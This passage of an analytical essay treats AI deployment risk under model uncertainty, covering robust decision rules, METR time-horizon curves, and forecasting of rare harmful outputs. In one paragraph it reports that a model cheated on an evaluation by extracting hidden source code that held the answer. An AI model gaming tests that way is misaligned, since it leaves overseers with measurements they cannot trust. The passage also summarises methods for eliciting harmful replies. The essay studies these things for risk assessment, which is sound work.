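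The same formula can also be derived by letting an opponent change both the weights and the models, with a relative entropy penalty on each change. A developer could instead name a set of acceptable priors and use the worst of them. If that set contains every possible prior, the result is again the robust criterion. Caution therefore amounts to complete distrust of any weighting of the models. That is a reasonable policy for someone who imposes risks on others and has no evidence for the weights, but it is not rationally required. A developer with good evidence that one model fits better than the others has grounds to use that evidence.

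When nobody believes that any of the models is correct, a model's weight can no longer be the probability that it is correct. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret the weight as the probability that the model is the best fit, meaning the closest to the truth by the chosen measure of distance. They assume that exactly one model is closest. If the true chance of an incident is 3%, the 0.8% model is the best fit of the three, and a developer could rightly give it all the weight. The developer would still need the penalty, because the weight doesn't measure how close that model is to the truth.

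### The Bayesian critique

The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) reject the whole approach in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. They argue that anyone who treats the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd. Those choices violate the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's axioms. It says that if two acts have the same consequence in some event, changing that shared consequence should not change how a person ranks them.

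The working paper version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), gives an example with an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown mix. A max-min bettor who considers every mix possible values a bet that pays 10 on black at 3.33 and the same bet on red at 0, since there may be no red balls. Before the draw, the bettor can pay 3 for an extra prize of 10 if the ball is yellow. After the draw, the bettor learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it is not, bets on black or red.

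For a bettor who does not pay, the best plan is to bet on black. For a bettor who pays, the best plan is to bet on red, because "red or yellow" certainly covers 80 balls, and the plan is worth 6.67 − 3 = 3.67. If the ball is not yellow, the two bettors have the same information and the same remaining choice, and differ only in the money already spent, yet under their plans they bet on different colours.

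Instead of following the plan, the bettor could reconsider once yellow is ruled out. Bayes' rule then puts the chance of black between one third and 1, and the chance of red between 0 and two thirds, depending on the mix. Black now has the better worst case, so the bettor who paid switches from red to black. In a variant of the example, switching leaves the bettor worse off in every state than another plan available from the start. A bettor who foresees this may pay not to learn whether the ball is yellow. It would be a drawback for AI safety if the rule could likewise lead a developer to refuse a free test.

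Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these results reflect trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. Refusing to look has a benefit because it commits the bettor to the original plan. *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* responds that many of the critique's main arguments do not apply to several newer models of ambiguity, and that Ellsberg's urn is too narrow a test. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that any choice of prior is arbitrary without information, and that it is more rational to admit this than to pretend to have grounds for one. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes a belief reasonable.

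The critique applies only partly to the robust criterion. It sets aside incomplete rankings, so it does not apply to the mental ranking. With a single structured model and a relative entropy penalty, the criterion also obeys the sure-thing principle, because it ranks acts by the average of −exp(−*u*/λ) under the model, as an ordinary Bayesian with that more risk-averse utility function would. With this penalty, the odd behaviour therefore comes from taking a minimum over several models, not from doubting each model.

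Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that ambiguity aversion is a rational response to a real opponent who can manipulate the odds. They think people avoid unknown odds in Ellsberg's experiment because they misapply a habit that serves them well against such opponents. An attacker who looks for the weakest point in a deployed system is a real opponent, so on their account ambiguity aversion is rational for AI misuse. Accidental failures are closer to draws from Ellsberg's urn, so their objection to ambiguity aversion still applies to them.

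Still, the problem of changing plans remains. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues avoid it in their investment example by having the investor commit to a full plan at the start. A developer that tests a system every few months would need to do something similar, such as publishing in advance what it will do after each possible result.

### Learning when every model may be wrong

Worst-case rules also respond poorly to evidence. Lanzani (2022), in *The Dynamics of Misspecification Fear*, observes that a worst-case rule with no weights on the models has no way to update unless the evidence rules a model out entirely. Suppose an AI system's failure rate is 0.2% per trial under one model and 0.8% under another, and the system passes 1,000 trials without a failure. That result is about 400 times as likely under the first model, so a Bayesian who began with equal weights would now give the second a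 weight of about 0.2%. The worst case over the two models stays at 0.8% however many trials the system passes, because a clean record is always possible at that rate. Analysts can remove the second model with a separate statistical test, but the worst-case rule does not specify when to do so.

Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, offers a way out. The decision-maker averages the robust scores, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and also adjusts the penalty weight to how well the models have fitted the data so far. In the notation used for the robust criterion (Lanzani's λ is the reciprocal), the penalty weight after *t* observations is

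λ = *c* × *t* / LLR,

where *c* is a positive constant and LLR is the log-likelihood ratio, a measure of how much better the best unstructured distribution explains the data than the best structured model does. If the structured models fit well, LLR stays small relative to *t*, λ rises and the decision-maker trusts them more. If they fit badly, λ stays low.

A betting game shows why this is useful. In each round a player can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out, and a bet wins or loses 1. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the player's two models put heads at 90% and 40%. The 40% model is closer to the truth in relative entropy (0.08 nats away, against 0.31), so a Bayesian comes to believe it and bets on tails forever. This loses 0.2 per round on average, while staying out loses nothing. Under Lanzani's rule, LLR/*t* settles at about 0.08 and λ at about 12 × *c*. Working through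 the formula for this game shows that the player ends up staying out if *c* is below 0.2.

Lanzani proves that, under some conditions, a suitable *c* keeps the long-run average payoff close to or above what the decision-maker could have guaranteed whatever happened, and close to the best achievable if one of the models is almost right. In some decision problems, no rule that adjusts distrust much faster or much more slowly provides both guarantees. A decision-maker whose models are wrong and who overreacts to poor fit may end up planning for the worst case among all the distributions that the models do not rule out, while one who underreacts may end up behaving like a Bayesian.

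The adjustment can also produce cycles, which Lanzani uses to explain swings in monetary policy. When the decision-maker acts cautiously, the models explain the results well, so the decision-maker distrusts them less and tries something bolder. The models then fail, and the decision-maker becomes cautious again. A developer could similarly widen access to a system after some months without incident and restrict it again after a surprise.

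Lanzani's result is encouraging for the guarantee on expected loss, because we can learn something from data about how far the models are from the truth. But it requires the same kind of decision and outcome to recur many times. Wrong answers to customers happen often enough for this, unlike a catastrophe that has never happened. A good long-run average is little help if we can't recover from a single bad outcome. The right *c* also depends on the decision problem, so someone using the rule still has to choose a number, though a different one.

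### What the axioms leave open

A theorem of this kind describes how a person who accepts certain principles should choose, given a set of models and an attitude towards them. It cannot show that the attitude is right. Without monitoring, a developer with λ = 100 holds back in the release example, while one with λ = 1,000 gives deployment a worst score of 0.16 and goes ahead. Both developers satisfy every axiom. The theorem makes the penalty unique for a given person only in the sense that an observer could work it out from enough of that person's choices. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may find it hard to specify their own degree of distrust, and look for estimation rules that perform fairly well across a range of values.

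The axioms constrain *Q* just as little. Every structured model has a rationale, but no axiom requires the rationale to be good. A developer whose models all give a serious incident a probability of one in a billion can satisfy every condition in this section and deploy almost anything. Showing that those models are bad requires evidence about the AI system.

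## Building a set of models from evaluation data

One way to get structured models is to fit several statistical curves to the same test results. METR's work on time horizons is a useful example because METR publishes its data and has checked how much its estimates depend on its assumptions. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, at which a fitted curve gives an AI system a chosen chance of success, usually 50%. It measures task difficulty rather than how long the system works, since AI systems usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, and METR later expanded the suite to 228.

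### From task results to a curve

The 228 tasks fall into 79 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. To time the tasks, METR hires skilled professionals to do them as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 29% of the tasks have no valid timing and carry an expert's estimate instead. The shortage is worst among the long tasks, with human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that METR puts at eight hours or more.

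The AI system attempts each task six or eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then assumes that the chance of success at a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the task length at which the chance of success is *p*:

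*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is therefore *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of *h* if β is 1 and a sixteenth of *h* if β is 0.5. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely, and gives less weight to tasks from larger families.

These two numbers have to describe the whole curve. The 80% horizon is therefore not a separate measurement, and a system that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, as one of the researchers behind the measure points out in a METR note on its limits. According to the same note, METR reports no 99% horizon because that would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

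### How easy tasks distort the estimate for hard ones

In March 2026 METR published a study of how much the horizons depend on such choices. METR had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a regularisation penalty on β² that made every curve a little too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

The study focuses on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which at the time had the longest measured 50% horizon, 11 hours 59 minutes. Few tasks are longer than that, so the shape of its curve depends heavily on assumptions.

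The logistic curve makes success on very short tasks almost certain, which is plainly wrong because AI systems occasionally fail them. A failure to which the curve assigned a probability of 1 in 1,000 lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 nats, ten times as much as a failure at even odds. The fitting procedure reduces that penalty by flattening the curve, which also raises the predicted success rate on long tasks, where there are few results to constrain it.

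METR showed the size of the effect by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and refitting the curve. Although the altered record is strictly better than the real one, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

The horizons determine the slopes through the formula β = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon). For the real data, horizons of 12 hours and about 1 hour 10 minutes give a β of 0.59. For the altered data, horizons of 9 hours and about 2 hours 5 minutes give a β of 0.95.

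| Task length | Chance of success, real data | Chance of success, altered data |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 100 hours | 22% | 9% |

The curves cross at about five and a half hours, so which one gives the higher risk depends on how long the harmful task would take a skilled person. The altered-data curve gives the higher risk for a 15-minute attack, and the real-data curve does for a 100-hour attack. The 100-hour figures are extrapolations, because 100 hours is more than three times the length of the longest task in the suite.

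### A worst case over curve shapes

The altered-data curve can't be a member of *Q* because METR made up some of the results behind it. But METR also fitted about ten other curves to the real results. Its variations included giving all AI systems the same slope and capping the chance of success at 99.5%, so that an occasional slip on a trivial task would matter less. METR also replaced the logistic formula with a Weibull curve, which treats failure at a task like a death in a survival study, and with a Cauchy curve, on which success falls off very slowly at long lengths. Other fits assumed no formula. One averaged the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

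Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied about 1.5-fold, and its 80% horizon about twofold, across the methods METR considered reasonable. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, refitted each curve and used it to predict the omitted results. The shared-slope logistic predicted best. The standard logistic, the Weibull curve, the capped logistic and a local regression predicted about as well as one another, so there is little reason in the data to exclude any of them.

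The table below treats four of these curves as *Q*. METR published the curves' horizons only after adjusting them for noise, but it also gave the percentage change, so the original values can be recovered. Putting task lengths into each formula then gives the success rates.

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 h | 1 h 10 min | 91% | 22% | 6.7% |
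| Capped logistic | 11.2 h | 1 h 17 min | 92% | 20% | 5.3% |
| Shared-slope logistic | 8.4 h | 1 h 36 min | 95% | 11% | 1.8% |
| Weibull | 11.2 h | 1 h 8 min | 90% | 13% | 0.2% |

A developer who follows the max-min rule and fears that the system will succeed at a harmful task has to use the highest rate in the relevant column. That rate is 95% for a 15-minute attack (from the shared-slope curve) and 22% for a 100-hour attack (from the standard curve). The shared-slope curve therefore has the same effect as the altered-data curve, but without invented results.

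The max-min rule barely changes the 50% horizon. Most of METR's alternatives lower that figure for recent systems, by up to 35%, so the standard curve is already about as pessimistic as any of them. The rule makes more difference at the 80% horizon, which the alternatives often raise and in some cases double. The standard 80% horizon is therefore not a cautious figure for a developer worried about misuse that involves short tasks done reliably.

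The choice of formula greatly affects predictions far beyond the data. The standard logistic and Weibull curves have nearly the same 50% and 80% horizons, but their success rates at 1,000 hours, about half a working year, differ by a factor of about 40. A Cauchy curve with the same two horizons as the standard logistic would give a 12% success rate at that length. We cannot tell from the suite's results which curve is closest to the truth there.

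### Which tasks are in the suite

METR concludes that task selection creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks in its suite are public, and a developer might have trained on them by accident. When METR left these tasks out, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The horizons of most other systems changed by only 5–10%.

Nearly all of the fall came from the five public tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. On one of them, Anthropic's previous model had never succeeded and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. The scores are probably genuine, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, METR found no sign that the model had memorised them, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. If they are, a few tasks that happen to suit one system can move its horizon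 more than any change of curve does.

METR allows for this with a bootstrap, refitting the curve many times to random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the resulting 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. With the slope held at 0.59, the ends of that interval give success rates of 15% and 44% at 100 hours, a wider range than the 11% to 22% from the four curves in the table.

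Even that interval depends partly on the logistic assumption, because results on ten-minute tasks affect the estimate of a horizon several hours long. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the best AI systems of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had just 14 tasks. In reply, one reader re-estimated the horizons by local regression, which relies on tasks roughly as long as the horizon itself, and got a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals.

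The estimates also changed when METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, the two suites measure slightly different things, and the new estimates don't simply correct the old ones.

The suite has too few long tasks to measure long horizons reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* fits a similar curve to a different suite, in which the system has to answer without written reasoning. That suite also lacked long tasks, so the analysts added ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed the system would score zero on all of them. This lowered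 the estimated horizon from 150 minutes to about 19 minutes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks on this suite that take a person about a working week. These tasks are longer than any in the old suite, so an analyst now has some evidence at lengths where the earlier curves were pure extrapolation. However, the lengths of the added tasks are human estimates, which can be far off.

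### Errors in the task lengths

METR's curves treat the human time for each task as exact. The METR study found that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Errors of this size tend to inflate the longest horizons, because the longest recorded task times are more likely to be too high than too low.

To gauge the effect, METR added extra random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This correction lowered the estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is not very reliable, since adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. METR cannot rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

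*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines a choice that works in the other direction. METR ignores failed human attempts, although someone giving up after six hours is evidence that the task may take longer than that. Counting these attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. For Opus 4.6, this would mean a 50% horizon of roughly 15 to 18 hours and a success rate of about 25% at 100 hours, up from 22%.

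That increase may be partly an illusion. The curve depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*, so if a change in the timing rules stretches every task length by the same factor, it stretches *h* too. An analyst who estimates the harmful task's length, *t*, under the same rules will get the same probability as before. Mixing conventions can make the probability wrong, for instance if the analyst takes *h* from METR's timings of successful attempts and *t* from a security expert's guess at how long an average attacker would need, including false starts.

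Scoring raises a similar problem. METR (2026) found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, which the system did more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one case the system extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. An analyst who wants to know whether the system can do honest engineering should count that as a failure. But if the feared harm is a computer intrusion, finding and exploiting a flaw in the test software is close to the relevant skill, so a curve fitted with such cases scored as successes arguably belongs in *Q* too.

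### Hidden difficulty and repeated attempts

The time a task takes humans is only a stand-in for how hard it is for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian estimate the difficulty directly, using methods that psychologists developed for scoring exams. In their fullest model, each task has a hidden difficulty that depends on its human time (through a flexible curve), its family, and effects specific to that task. Each of 26 AI systems has an ability, and its chance of success depends on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty.

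This model and a simpler version both predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Estimated difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves nearly match the logistic for the strongest systems, so adding them to *Q* would barely change a bound for a frontier model.

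Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could level off again among tasks longer than those in the suite, which suggests another candidate for the set. If difficulty were flat from 30 hours to 100, Opus 4.6 would succeed at a 100-hour task as often as at a 30-hour one, which is 37% of the time on the standard curve.

The model also corrects the standard fit's mistake of treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent. If they were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one system at one task would be all passes or all fails. The actual figure is 83%. Similarly, METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

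The risk from an attacker who keeps trying depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts at a 100-hour attack, each with a 22% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 92%. If the system can always do 22% of such tasks and never do the others, the chance is still 22%. Both cases have the same success curve and time horizon, so a structured model of misuse also needs an assumption about repeated attempts. The high figure of 83% suggests that attempts are some way from fully independent.

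Other models of ability do not use the time humans take to complete tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses similar statistics to combine scores on many benchmarks into one number for each system. It depends less on any one set of tasks than METR's horizon does. But the number has no natural unit, and an analyst would need another way to link it to the probability of a harmful act. The analyst could regress time horizons on index scores, but that would reintroduce the weaknesses of the horizons.

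### What earns a model a place in *Q*

The axioms don't specify which models belong in the set, so the analyst must set the standards. For curves fitted to test results, a natural minimum is that each curve uses real data and predicts left-out results about as well as the other curves. This excludes the curve fitted to altered data and the curve with the mistaken penalty, which has no rationale now that METR has called the penalty an error.

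Each model in *Q* must also produce an estimate for the harm in question. A rolling average of success rates can be in *Q* for a 15-minute attack, but not for a 100-hour one, because it gives no estimate there. The analyst should not treat the missing estimate as zero, since no value of λ can correct for that.

The first item on Nguyen and Fithian's checklist for judging such measures is whether the tasks represent the real work, which is the hardest standard to meet. METR found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In the November update, METR staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI systems were useful. A curve from self-contained coding tasks may be a good model of an attack that consists of writing code but a poor model of one that requires months of judgement and dealing with people. It would probably overstate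 the risk of the longer attack, but a bound that is too high for an irrelevant reason is still hard to defend.

Sampling error is a less obvious candidate for *Q*. Formenti's question about ambiguity is whether more evidence would settle the matter. Here it would, because more long tasks would narrow the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The curves inside that interval therefore belong in *Q*, which leaves the penalty to cover errors that more tasks of the same kind would not reveal. The analyst should fix the confidence level in advance, because with enough random resamples a few will produce absurdly long horizons, and a worst case over all of them would depend more on the number of resamples than on the AI system.

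The table shows the effect of each choice for a single attempt at a 100-hour attack that would cause a loss of 100 if it succeeded. Each row adds one model to those above it. The loss and the value of λ are invented, as before.

| Models in *Q* | Highest success rate | Robust loss at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-slope logistic and Weibull | 13% | 20.0 |
| Add the standard logistic | 22% | 32.2 |
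| Add a logistic fitted to private tasks only | 22% | 32.2 |
| Add a curve that is flat from 30 to 100 hours | 37% | 48.9 |
| Add the upper end of the 95% interval | 44% | 56.2 |

The private-tasks curve gives a success rate of 15%, so adding it to *Q* doesn't change the result. Replacing the full-suite curves with it could change the result, and a developer would need evidence that the public scores were contaminated to justify doing so. The flat curve is debatable because its only support is a flat stretch among much shorter tasks. If *Q* already includes the interval, though, including the flat curve doesn't affect the result.

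A developer who wants to release a system has a reason to look for faults only in the model that sets the bound, because dropping any other would not change it. Keeping only the curve with the best predictions would leave the shared-slope logistic and lower the predicted success rate from 44% to 11%. But that curve's advantage in METR's comparison came from results on tasks of 30 hours or less, and those results are weak evidence about a 100-hour task. The safest course is for the developer to publish the criteria for including models before running the tests, and to apply them as strictly to the models that favor release as to the others.

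## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

METR could fit curves to Opus 4.6's results because the system succeeded at some tasks and failed at others. Many dangerous behaviours never appear in a test, so there is no such variation to fit. A test with no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If a system does something harmful in a fraction *p* of its uses, the chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. So after *n* trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

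Three hundred trials without a failure therefore put the failure rate below 1%. Over a million uses, there could still be anywhere from zero to about 10,000 failures. Testers would need three million trials without a failure to show that the expected number of failures in a million uses is below one. The rule assumes that the trials are independent, so 30 prompts tried ten times each provide less evidence than 300 different prompts.

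The rule gives an analyst a better figure than zero to put into a structured model. After 50 failed attempts at an attack, the analyst can include a success rate of 6% in *Q*. But bounds like this are too loose for a system with millions of users, which can fail in ways that testers had almost no chance of observing, as Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. A tighter estimate requires more information from each trial.

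### Measuring how close a query comes to failure

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get that information from near misses. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that usually produces a refusal may occasionally produce harmful instructions. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a reply shows the behaviour being tested for. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and another with a probability of 1 in a billion can both pass a single test.

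For many harmful requests, a model has a small chance of giving a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

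Sampling 10,000 replies per query takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce this by altering the model's internal activations so that harmful replies become more common. They then discount each harmful reply according to how much more likely the alteration made it. Their method matches the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights. Jones and colleagues mostly use a stand-in that they can calculate without sampling, the probability that the model replies with one particular harmful sentence. This leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions.

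### Extending a line to more queries

The forecast is about the worst queries, since they carry much of the risk. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

using natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has a score of −1.53 and 50% has a score of 0.37. The score rises with the probability and has no upper limit, which makes it easier to extrapolate than a probability that cannot exceed 1.

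Next comes an assumption from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest of a great many draws roughly follows a Gumbel distribution. If the scores behave this way, the logarithm of *S*(ψ), the fraction of queries that score above ψ, is close to a straight line at high scores:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, with *a* negative.

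Jones and colleagues estimate *a* and *b* by fitting this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that one query in *n* exceeds (not to be confused with the set of models *Q*). Then *S* equals 1/*n* at that score, so

−log *n* = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*,

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Undoing the conversion gives the forecast elicitation probability, exp(−exp(−*Q*(*n*))). The 2025 paper prints log *n* − *b* instead of the log *n* + *b* used here, but the minus sign does not follow from the preceding line in that paper. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a follow-up, uses the plus sign.

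An invented example shows how much the sign matters. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, the line gives the one-in-100 query an elicitation probability of one in a million and the one-in-1,000 query a probability of one in 10,000. Then *a* is −5.68 and *b* is −19.5. The forecast for the worst query in a deployment is 0.2% for 10,000 queries, 1.7% for 100,000 and 6.5% for a million. With the printed sign, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 99.6%. That formula could hardly have produced forecasts as accurate as the published ones, so the sign is probably a misprint.

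Many slightly less dangerous queries add to the risk from the worst one. The worst query alone has a 1.7% chance of producing a harmful reply, but if each of the 100,000 queries in the example gets one reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 12%. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk and forecast it too.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with the worst query in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, which had no safety training. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which amounts to a log-normal distribution for −log *p*.

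| Forecast of the worst query | Line through top ten scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The average error fell from 2.0 powers of ten with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three powers of ten on average.

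The method did better on some other measures. When Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term, the average error was 0.17 powers of ten. In cases where no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but some deployment query did, the method predicted that one would 75% of the time. The researchers also tested whether any of about 100,000 system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.06 powers of ten, but many of these probabilities were already fairly high, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

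### Why the forecast is not a bound

About a third of the forecasts for the worst query were too low, so they can't be treated as bounds. Even a perfectly accurate line would not give a bound, because the forecast is the score that one query in *n* exceeds, and the chance that at least one of *n* queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*, or about 63%. A developer who wants only a 5% chance of a worse query has to read the line at about 20 times the planned number of queries. In the example with 100,000 queries, this raises the forecast from 1.7% to 8.8%.

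The real forecasts were too low less than 63% of the time because the fitting method is biased upward. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 score, but on a logarithmic scale that score is rarer on average. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that, for a perfectly straight tail and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast matches the worst query expected in a deployment 4.6 times larger than the real one. This bias provides some safety margin, but nobody chose its size, and it can disappear if the tail isn't straight.

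The forecast is too low when the tail bends towards higher scores, or when the test happens to miss a rare kind of query. Suppose one real query in 10,000 uses a trick that always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such queries, while a deployment of 90,000 will contain about nine. If the test misses them, its ten highest scores come only from ordinary queries, and no line fitted to those scores can reveal the trick.

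Schwarzer and Niekum found errors in this direction on real prompts. They used the prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The score measured how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this training reduced the forecast's squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The training requires care, because a model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from 11% to over 50%. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work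 on the systems that worry developers most.

### Adding a margin from past errors

A developer who can't retrain the system can make the forecast more cautious by raising it by the largest amount that similar past forecasts fell short. Suppose the developer has forecasts and outcomes for 19 substances and needs a forecast for a twentieth. If the twentieth is like another random draw from the same pool, there is at most a 1 in 20 chance that its forecast falls short by more than any of the others did. The raised forecast is therefore a bound with 95% confidence, without assuming anything about the shape of the tail.

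If the largest shortfall was a factor of ten, the forecast of 1.7% becomes a bound of 17%. A factor of a thousand raises the bound to 100%, which is no help. The margin also has to come from forecasts that extrapolated as far as the one it is applied to. Jones and colleagues could check their worst-query forecasts only up to 90,000 queries, because finding the true answer for a billion would have cost too much. A margin from those checks may be far too small for a popular chatbot.

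Forecasters can also use past errors to correct the forecast up or down, but this has the same weakness as the line. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum found that such a correction reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. Two passwords can have similar test scores even when the hidden attacks work much better on one than on the other, so a correction based on the forecast will be about the same for both.

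### Taking the worst of several tail shapes

The other way is to put several tail shapes into *Q* and take the worst case. All three shapes below match the example's line at the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 queries, where there are data. The heavy tail is a generalized Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 0.2, so its scores rise faster and faster as queries become rarer.

| Shape of the score's tail | Worst query in 100,000 | Worst query in 1,000,000 |
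|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Straight line | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Heavy | 17% | 71% |

The max-min rule uses the bottom row. Ten test scores would rarely be enough to rule out any of these shapes, so it is reasonable to include them all in *Q*. The result depends strongly on how heavy a tail the analyst includes, and a shape parameter of 0.2 is only an illustration. A developer could estimate the parameter from a larger evaluation and include in *Q* the values within its confidence interval.

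None of these shapes covers a trick that is missing from the test queries. An analyst could add a model in which some fraction of real queries always causes a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, a kind of query that is absent from 1,000 test queries could still make up 0.3% of real ones, or 300 in a deployment of 100,000. Once that model is in *Q*, the worst case is no better than the elementary bound, even with the data on near misses. To get a tighter bound, the developer needs evidence about what kinds of query exist, for example from logs of earlier products or red-team searches.

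### What relative entropy does to a fitted tail

The robust criterion considers every distribution near the structured models, but how it treats a tail depends on how it measures "near", so a long list of shapes may still be necessary. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) studies the worst tail among all distributions within a fixed distance of a fitted one. The criterion penalizes distance instead of limiting it, but for any one event a limit has the same effect as some penalty.

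They show that relative entropy permits extremely heavy tails. If the fitted model is a Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding *x* falls roughly like e^(−*x*). But distributions arbitrarily close to it in relative entropy can have tails that fall only about as fast as 1/*x*, so the worst-case average can be infinite. If the fitted tail is already a power law, the worst-case tail falls only logarithmically.

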